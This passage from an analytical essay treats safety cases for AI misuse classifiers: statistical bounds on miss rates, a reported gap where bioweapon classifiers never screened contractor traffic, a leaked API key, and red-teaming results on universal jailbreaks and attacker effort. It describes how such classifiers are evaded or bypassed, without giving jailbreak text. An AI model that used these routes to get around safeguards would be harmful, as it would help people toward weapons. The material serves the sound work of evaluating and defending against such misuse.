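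The proofs do affect how such a bound should be worded. Someone with no skill may be able to run a program that applies a disguise like Ball and colleagues', even though inventing one takes a cryptographer. The safety case therefore has to cover methods that novices can get from others, because a bound based only on what novices can invent would fail as soon as an expert published a working tool.

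### How car engineers treat unknown scenarios

Car makers have a similar problem, and their standard for it, ISO 21448 (2022), doesn't require a complete list. It deals with cars that behave dangerously even though nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes the side of a white lorry for bright sky. Nobody can list every combination of light, weather, road and traffic that might cause such an error.

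Engineers who follow the standard classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, so they can deal with those too. They set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, then argue that the remaining risk, including from scenarios still unknown, meets those criteria.

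An unlisted failure mode of a classifier is an unknown hazardous scenario in this sense, and the approach works well for ordinary misses. A developer can draw new samples of real requests, measure how often unfamiliar failures appear and estimate statistically how many remain. The samples have to be new, a point thezvi makes about Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Having an answer to each is good evidence about unlisted dangers only if nobody prepared for those eight in particular.

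The comparison is much weaker for deliberate evasion. An attacker can study a classifier and look for the inputs it handles worst, whereas fog forms regardless of a car camera's weaknesses. A failure that is very rare in ordinary use may therefore be the one that every attacker exploits. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity attacks to other standards. A safety case for a classifier can borrow the standard's approach to unknowns, but needs separate evidence about people trying to evade the classifier.

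### The traffic that Anthropic's classifiers never saw

Anthropic overlooked a large coverage gap for eleven months, even though such gaps should be the easiest failures to list. It disclosed the gap in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap opened in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

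The cause was a single flag on the platforms' traffic that was meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone looking for a harmful conversation later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

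Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Other contractor traffic | 62 |

Staff read all 62 of the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

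This is reassuring, though less so than the size of the review suggests. Sonnet 5, acting as a classifier, missed some harmful transcripts itself, and staff could not tell how many from the ones it flagged. Short conversations are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. They would not have taken a novice through a whole weapons project, but thezvi argues that an attacker may lack only one or a few particular things, which a single exchange could supply. Someone splitting a project into harmless-looking questions would also produce a series of short conversations.

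Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and rated the risk as very low. Because of the discovery, it changed that rating to low in August, writing that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The classifiers had not got worse in the meantime. The original argument had left out a route to the model, and no evidence about the other routes could have made up for that omission.

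A second failure on the same platforms was discovered in April 2026, this time through an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. For about two weeks, they could use models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no blocking biological classifiers in place. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Fast repair is valuable, but Anthropic could begin only after someone reported the problem.

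Anthropic's red teams spent many hours trying to get past its classifiers. Their results were evidence about how hard the classifiers are to evade, but had no bearing on traffic the classifiers never saw. Suppose a classifier screens 99% of traffic and misses 1% of the harmful requests it sees. If harmful requests are spread evenly, about 2% get through, and a perfect classifier screening the same traffic would still let through 1%. If attackers know about the unscreened route, all their requests can get through. thezvi suspects that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

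A safety case therefore needs separate evidence of coverage. A developer can test every route with harmless requests that should trigger the classifier, and can compare the number of exchanges the model handled with the number the classifier scored. The count of handled exchanges has to come from an independent source, such as billing or computing records, because a fault that disables a classifier may also disable its logs. These checks would probably have exposed the human-feedback gap early, but they work only on routes that someone remembers to include. Anthropic similarly wrote that the discovery of this gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

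## How much does a test that finds no failure prove?

A classifier that blocks all 10,000 harmful requests in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero, because the developer may have been lucky. If the developer drew the requests at random from the same source as real harmful requests, statistics can limit how high the miss rate could plausibly be. Attackers who choose their inputs break that assumption, but the random case is the place to start because it shows the most that testing can prove.

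### The rule of three

If a classifier misses a fraction *p* of harmful requests, it blocks a random one with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent ones in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make that run less than 5% likely. The largest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, so *pn* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) and *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

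After 10,000 trials with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 misses in a million harmful requests.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Misses in a million harmful requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.0001% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

xAI's ceiling of one answer in twenty restricted queries would therefore need only about 60 clean trials. A test with a few misses also gives a bound, though a looser one. One miss in *n* trials raises it from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two misses raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

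The trials must be independent. If a developer writes 100 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times, the test has 10,000 entries. But if all the rewordings of a request get the same verdict, the developer has run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

The developer also can't test many classifiers and report only the best result. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of no misses in 10,000 trials. If a developer tests ten such classifiers separately, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have no misses.

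The condition about the source is the hardest to meet. A developer who searches past traffic for real harmful requests will mostly find those a classifier flagged, and testing a similar classifier on them is close to circular. Staff could instead read a random sample of the traffic that passed. If they read 10,000 exchanges and find nothing harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of passed exchanges are harmful. If a billion exchanges passed, nearly 300,000 of them could still be harmful.

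A safety case also has to state what counts as a trial, because a language model's output is partly random and a user can ask the same question again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful queries to five small open models trained to refuse such queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times each. Innocent rewording of a query could also change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

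These models ran without a classifier, but an output classifier faces the same randomness because each retry gives it a new answer to classify. A bound on misses per attempt therefore gives a much weaker bound on what a user can get by retrying many times.

### Why testing can't show extremely low failure rates

Engineers encountered the limits of tests that find no failure long before AI companies did. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement isn't excessive, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

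Suppose a program runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, and an observer had no prior opinion about its failure rate. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, the observer should conclude that the program has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving a further time *t*. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

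An observer with a more favourable prior opinion needs less testing, but then the conclusion comes mostly from that opinion. In one example, the target is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To conclude that the system meets the target, the observer essentially has to believe that it does before the test begins.

A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such a strong belief either. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer whose last five classifiers all met their target, that is 6/7, or about 86%.

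Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics wouldn't solve this, because the problem is a shortage of evidence. Engineers can instead design the larger system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry took this approach by forbidding anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of safety software but also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

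A classifier, like a reactor's emergency shutdown system, matters only when something dangerous is happening, so the natural measure is failures per harmful request. Suppose attackers make 1,000 harmful requests a year and the developer wants at most a 10% chance of missing even one. That requires a miss rate of about one in 10,000, which 30,000 trials without a miss would support. An automated test can run that many. With a million harmful requests a year, the same goal requires 30 million such trials, all independent and realistic. For many threat models, making the trials realistic is therefore probably harder than running enough of them.

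When developers fix faults as testing reveals them, reliability can improve much more slowly than testing time grows. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system tested this way. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the ones that remain take longest to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

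Retraining a classifier to stop a jailbreak, like any fix, can introduce a new fault, and nobody can put a limit in advance on how bad that fault might be. The old version's failure-free trials are evidence about the new version only if the developer can argue that retraining didn't introduce such a fault. The simplest way to show this is to test the new version on fresh requests.

### Counting the kinds of failure

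So far, we have counted all failures alike, whatever their cause. When the list of failure modes is incomplete, a safety case also needs an estimate of how many future failures will be of kinds nobody has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 random attempts and 40 get past the classifier. Staff sort these 40 failures into 12 kinds, five of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of failures, which here is 5/40, or 12.5%.

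To see why, suppose we pick one of the 40 attacks at random. The chance that none of the other 39 is of the same kind is 5/40, because five of the attacks were the only ones of their kind. Since the attacks came in random order, the last one is also a random pick, so it had about a 12.5% chance of being of a new kind when it arrived. The next attack should have almost the same chance.

Dividing by attempts instead of failures gives 5/10,000, or 0.05%, which is an estimate of how often a harmful request gets through in a way that isn't on the list. If the developer fixes all 12 known kinds of failure completely and breaks nothing else, the miss rate should fall from 0.4% to about 0.05%.

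This is a direct but rough estimate of the risk from unlisted failure modes. Another sample of 40 attacks could easily contain three or eight kinds seen once, which would give 7.5% or 20%. The estimate also does not measure how severe the unseen failures are, and one unseen kind that works as a universal jailbreak is far worse than fifty that each leak one harmless detail.

A larger difficulty is that the answer depends on how staff sort the attacks. Here are four ways to sort the same 40:

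| How staff sort the attacks | Kinds seen once | Estimated share of unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the rare attacks count as one kind, "codes" | 2 | 5% |
| The original 12 kinds | 5 | 12.5% |
| Each language and each cipher counts separately | 20 | 50% |
| Each distinct wording counts separately | 40 | 100% |

A developer could get almost any number by choosing the categories after seeing the results, so they have to set the sorting rule first. A sensible rule for a safety case is that two attacks are of the same kind if the same fix stops both. The number then estimates the share of future failures that the existing fixes won't stop. To check the sorting, the developer can withhold some attacks of each kind from retraining and see whether the retrained classifier blocks them.

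### What software testers learned from fuzzing

Good–Turing estimates have been tried for years in fuzzing, a form of automated software testing that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program and checks for crashes. *STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, treats fuzzing as a version of the ecologist's problem of estimating how many species a survey has missed. Fuzzers often run for a long time without finding a bug, so testers count the pieces of the program's code that each input reaches. Every new bug counts as a discovery, but most discoveries are just new code, so the chance of a discovery is an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance of finding a new bug.

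Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show how much the definition of a kind matters here. After they fuzzed the program Freetype2 for 24 hours, 425 pieces of code had each been reached by only one input. Many of these pieces lay on the same path through the program, so an input that reached one reached them all. Grouping them left 59 clusters. When the researchers ran the same number of inputs again, 58 inputs reached new code. The grouped count predicted this number almost exactly, while the raw count was about seven times too high.

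Both counts greatly overestimated the risk of new bugs. In four programs with real bugs, the standard Good–Turing estimate had an average error of between 124 and 3,557 times the true risk, and grouping reduced this to between 39 and 348 times. For a safety case, overestimating the risk is better than underestimating it, because it only leads the developer to test longer than necessary.

The error goes the other way when the search adapts to what it finds. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it, so the chance of a discovery rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in such searches. A tester who relied on them might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

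In an invented example, a fuzzer tries 99,000 random inputs and reaches no new code. It then finds a promising starting point, and of the next 1,000 inputs, 100 each reach a different piece of new code. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reaches new code is 100 divided by all 100,000 inputs, or 0.1%, although the current chance is nearer 10%. The estimate is too low because it still counts the early inputs, which came from a worse search.

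The existing corrections for this bias are crude. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for fuzzers that learn. One counts only recent discoveries, and its estimates were at least a hundred times too low on all eight programs. The other two average separate estimates for each starting point, and their results were typically between ten and a hundred times too high. According to *STADS*, however, the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down.

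Red teams also learn as they test, because testers try variations on requests that nearly get through and share what works with colleagues. A Good–Turing estimate from a red team's log is therefore likely to be too low while the team is still improving, and more reliable once the team has gone a long time without progress. The code-counting bound is harder to apply to a classifier, which runs the same code on every request and so leaves no unexplored code to count. Counting the tactics that testers have tried is a poor substitute, because a familiar tactic may succeed with slightly different wording.

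### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

The rule of three counts a request that the system barely handled safely the same as one it handled easily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mainly at Anthropic, take these near misses into account. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a large deployment.

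The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that these points often lie near a straight line.
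4. Fit the line and extend it to rarer queries.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, suppose the riskiest query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. The tenth riskiest, which stands for the worst query in a typical batch of 100, has a chance of one in a million. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it has shrunk by a third while the number of queries grew tenfold. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

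| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query gives a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries designed to draw out instructions. They made forecasts from small subsets of these queries and compared the forecasts with the riskiest query in much larger subsets. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

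Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. Many of these errors were in tiny probabilities, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

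A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they were right 75% of the time about when the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

These are good results for such a small test, but the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while real services handle billions of requests. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. A developer could apply the method to a classifier by scoring the chance that the model gives a harmful answer and the classifier passes it, but the published accuracy figures are for models without a classifier.

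Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's answer begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They note that the forecast assumes the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment and the test set contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures.

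The second assumption is the important one for unlisted failure modes. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If common inputs carry little information about the rare kind, no statistical method can use them to predict these failures. This may explain why the method did better on Jones and colleagues' queries. One model wrote them all from similar instructions, whereas real users' queries are more varied.

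Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it so that its riskiest answers follow the line, and in two artificial settings this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. The idea is promising for classifiers too, but the training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it helps least with kinds of input nobody has thought of.

### Other methods from 2026

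Several newer methods try to measure rare failures with fewer samples. The most common is importance sampling, in which researchers sample from an altered source where failures are frequent, then weight each result to correct for the alteration. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

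Importance sampling can fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate can collapse if the altered source rarely produces some of the routes to failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical. For the lowest of these, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the failure and returns an estimate of zero, which a developer might mistake for evidence of safety.

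In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, rather than an altered one, but repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. OpenAI has taken a more direct approach by simulating deployment with realistic prompts, though *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this loses precision once events become rare enough. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

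With all these methods, it takes less work to measure failures on inputs that somebody has specified. This helps with known dangers, such as a particular weapon question that the system almost always refuses. None of the methods can produce a kind of input that is missing from the source.

### When each bound may enter a safety case

In a safety case, each of these results substitutes the test for the world, so the developer has to defend the side-claim that the test resembles the world. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly says that security certificates should state the conditions under which their statistical guarantees hold. For Good–Turing, the condition is that the attacker's resources and the efficiency of the attacker's search tool are similar to the tester's or lower.

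| Bound | Conditions for using it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Independent trials from a stated source, on the version and threshold that the developer will deploy, with every test run reported | A maximum miss rate per attempt for requests from that source |
| Good–Turing | A sorting rule fixed in advance, and a search that has stopped improving or a correction for learning | The approximate share of future failures that will be of unseen kinds |
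| Extrapolation from near misses | A line that also fits held-out data, a test set with the rare kinds of input, and a stated margin for error | A forecast of the worst request in a larger deployment |
| Importance sampling | An altered source that reaches every important route to failure | The probability of a rare failure on specified inputs |

If extrapolating from test results gives a high forecast of failures, that is a good reason to delay a release, even if the method is rough. A low forecast is much weaker support for going ahead, because the forecast will be too low if the test left out a kind of input that causes failures.

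A developer who meets the conditions for the rule of three might write: "At threshold 0.5, this version of the classifier misses fewer than 0.03% of single requests from our automated red-teaming system, with 95% confidence." This claim is narrow enough to be true. To extend it to real attackers, the developer needs evidence that they would get past the classifier no more often than the red-teaming system does. Running that system for longer won't provide this evidence.

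## What changes when attackers adapt to the classifier?

An attacker who finds a kind of request that a classifier misses will keep sending it, so the average miss rate no longer predicts how much gets through. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of the same large test. Classifier A's misses are scattered, and a wording that works for one question fails for the next. Classifier B catches everything except requests in one unusual style, which make up 1% of the test. An attacker who tries requests at random gets about one answer in a hundred from either classifier, but one who works out the style gets every answer from B and still only about one in a hundred from A.

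The average also depends on which attacks are in the test, so a model has no true failure rate until someone specifies the attacks. Sharma and colleagues report two success rates for jailbreak attempts on versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had no classifier and relied on their own training to refuse. The rate was 86% for attempts written by a program, after the researchers had removed any that failed even on a model without safety training. It was about 14% for a sample of attempts typed by human red-teamers, who had often changed their questions so much that even a model without safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time.

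A safety case can instead estimate how much effort an attacker needs before the first success, whichever way past the classifier the attacker finds.

### Measuring effort instead of time

In the early 1990s, computer security ratings, such as the levels in the US government's Orange Book, mostly reflected the safeguards that designers had built in. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that nobody could tell from these ratings how well a system would resist attack. They wanted a measure like the ones reliability engineers use, such as the average time to failure.

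Time itself doesn't work, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with the attacker's effort, which covers money, hours, experience and ability. It also covers work done elsewhere, such as practising on a different system. If *E* is the effort an attacker spends before the first breach, the security of the system is the function

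R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system is still unbreached after effort *e*. In the simplest case, attackers find breaches at a constant rate λ per hour, and R(e) = exp(−λe). At one breach per 1,000 hours, an attacker with 100 hours to spend has about a 10% chance of success.

The measure counts only the first breach through each weakness, since later ones may take little effort. A universal jailbreak is an extreme case because it may take weeks to find, but anyone who gets a copy can use it the same day.

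Littlewood and colleagues were tentative about this, and doubted that anyone could list all possible attacks even in principle, because sometimes the attacker's role is "to invent that which has not been thought of". They suggested experiments with "tame" attackers. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues ran two to study how to measure effort and reward, and described them in *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995). Effort proved hard to quantify. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* treats it as a complex variable that includes the attacker's education, skill and experience. AI companies usually report it as hours of red-teaming, which leaves those things out.

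### The tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype classifier system over two months, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. The researchers explained the system's architecture and offered up to $15,000 per report. For most of the programme, they also told participants which answers had counted and then allowed one retry.

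The participants spent over 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five in full detail. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so ten easier questions might have given a different result.

This is good evidence about the prototype, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. Participants also had little financial reason to look for anything stronger once they had reached half the detail. Payments totaled $95,000, or very roughly $20 an hour, which may not have kept the best people interested for long.

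Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic then built a more practical system to block help with chemical weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. They also report that the system refused over 95% of attempts that used methods absent from its training, and that no single method got answers to all ten test questions. The remaining misses therefore looked more like classifier A's than classifier B's. However, the researchers had used their collection of jailbreak attempts to set the thresholds, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. The attempts were also fixed in advance, so nobody was studying the system's refusals and trying again.

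Attackers had a chance to adapt in February 2025, when Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, since it needed changes between questions and parts of one answer supplied in advance.

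Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice with a weapon recipe could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those people found. However, a real attacker has more than a week.

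In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described tests of the two-stage system by Cunningham and colleagues. In the system's final form, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and the whole system adds about 1% to the compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

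Anthropic expresses this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate for any of its methods. Attempts are a poor unit because testers could halve the rate by sending twice as many hopeless messages, even if the system were no better. The figure of one vulnerability in 1,700 hours is harder to inflate, but it still depends on who did the testing.

### What 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak proves

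If testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the rule of three puts the discovery rate at no more than about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. Suppose people attack the released classifier for 10,000 hours a month, the equivalent of about 60 people working full time. If they are as effective per hour as the testers, they could find as many as ten universal jailbreaks a month on average, which would still be consistent with the test result.

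The true rate may be far lower, but a developer would need a longer test to show this. Lowering the limit from ten a month to one would take 30,000 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, which would cost $600,000 at $20 an hour. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate of the effort in their own test was 4,720 hours, which would lower the limit to about six a month. However, they based the estimate partly on participants' self-reported hours and note that it may be too high.

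The same calculation gives a limit for each of Anthropic's tests:

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest discovery rate that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited participants | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Two-stage system, January 2026 | 1,700 | 0 | One per 570 hours |

The newest system is probably the best of the three deployable systems, but it has the weakest limit because its red team spent fewer hours on it. A developer who improves a classifier but tests it for less time has a weaker argument for its safety than before.

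### Attackers differ in skill, and they learn

The calculation so far treats all hours of attack as equal, which makes a thousand people who try for one hour each as dangerous as one person who tries for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues wrote down this model and called it "very naïve".

Suppose instead that experts find one universal jailbreak per 200 hours and everyone else finds none. If experts contributed only 100 of the 3,000 test hours, the test would have a 61% chance of finding nothing. After release, a well-funded group that put in 10,000 expert hours should expect to find 50, five times the supposed limit. The developer can avoid this mistake by calculating a separate limit for experts, whose 100 hours rule out only rates above one per 33 hours.

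The discovery rate also changes over time. Attackers tend to try their most promising ideas first, which makes the rate fall as those ideas run out. They also learn from failures, their own and other people's, which makes it rise. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel out, but said only experiments could show whether they do. The assumption of a constant rate is easiest to defend when many unconnected people each try briefly and give up.

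To see how much this matters, suppose that attackers carry on where the testers stopped. After 3,000 hours without a discovery, the test allows an expected total of up to three discoveries in those hours, whatever the pattern. The forecast for the next 10,000 hours depends heavily on the pattern:

| How total discoveries grow | Most to expect in the next 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Slowing down: four times the hours give twice the discoveries | 3 |
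| Constant rate | 10 |
| Speeding up: twice the hours give four times the discoveries | 53 |

Successful attacks seem to have become more frequent during Anthropic's public challenge. All four successful participants finished in the last two of the seven days, which had a less than 1% chance of happening if success was equally likely on each day. This may be partly because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day and answering eight questions takes a while. But participants may also have learned from their failures during the week, and a safety case that assumes a constant success rate would not account for that.

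### What outside testers have measured

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures attackers' effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models, plus 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

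| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These results also show how wrong the assumption of equal skill can be. The expert used the same building blocks as the random search, but the expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely to be universal against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini.

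The dollar figures are rough. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok at $24, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A more careful calculation by Timm and colleagues, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, gives $206. On that basis, Grok's jailbreaks in the other domains where random search succeeded cost $102 to $164, and Gemini's cost $307 to $581. The search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every calculation that Timm and colleagues tried.

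The $14,000 figure for breaking Claude or GPT is a lower bound on the average cost, calculated by applying the rule of three to a search that found nothing. A longer search with the same result would have given a higher figure. Because the bound is on the average, a lucky attacker could pay much less.

The true jailbreak counts may be higher, because the automated graders missed about 24% of real jailbreaks in a check against human judgements. The graders also did not check whether answers were accurate, so the counts may overstate how much useful help attackers got. Anthropic had found that some jailbreaks make a model much less capable, cutting its score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve, so a safety case shouldn't rely on it.

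A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance to people who use known methods without adapting them. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards has the same scope. It requires developers to deploy safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably getting practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. A model that fails can be broken in ways that competitors already prevent, which is a strong defeater for any claim that its classifier is hard to evade. Passing is much weaker evidence, and FAR.AI says that passing doesn't show a model is secure.

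The best public figures on attackers who adapt come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. This is real progress, but part of the fortyfold difference may reflect whether somebody had already published a method. The expert found and applied a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but had to develop something new for the later one.

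The time it takes to jailbreak a model also varies between companies and subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, put it at around 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others'. He also gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, so a developer can't assume that a new model will be as robust as the last one.

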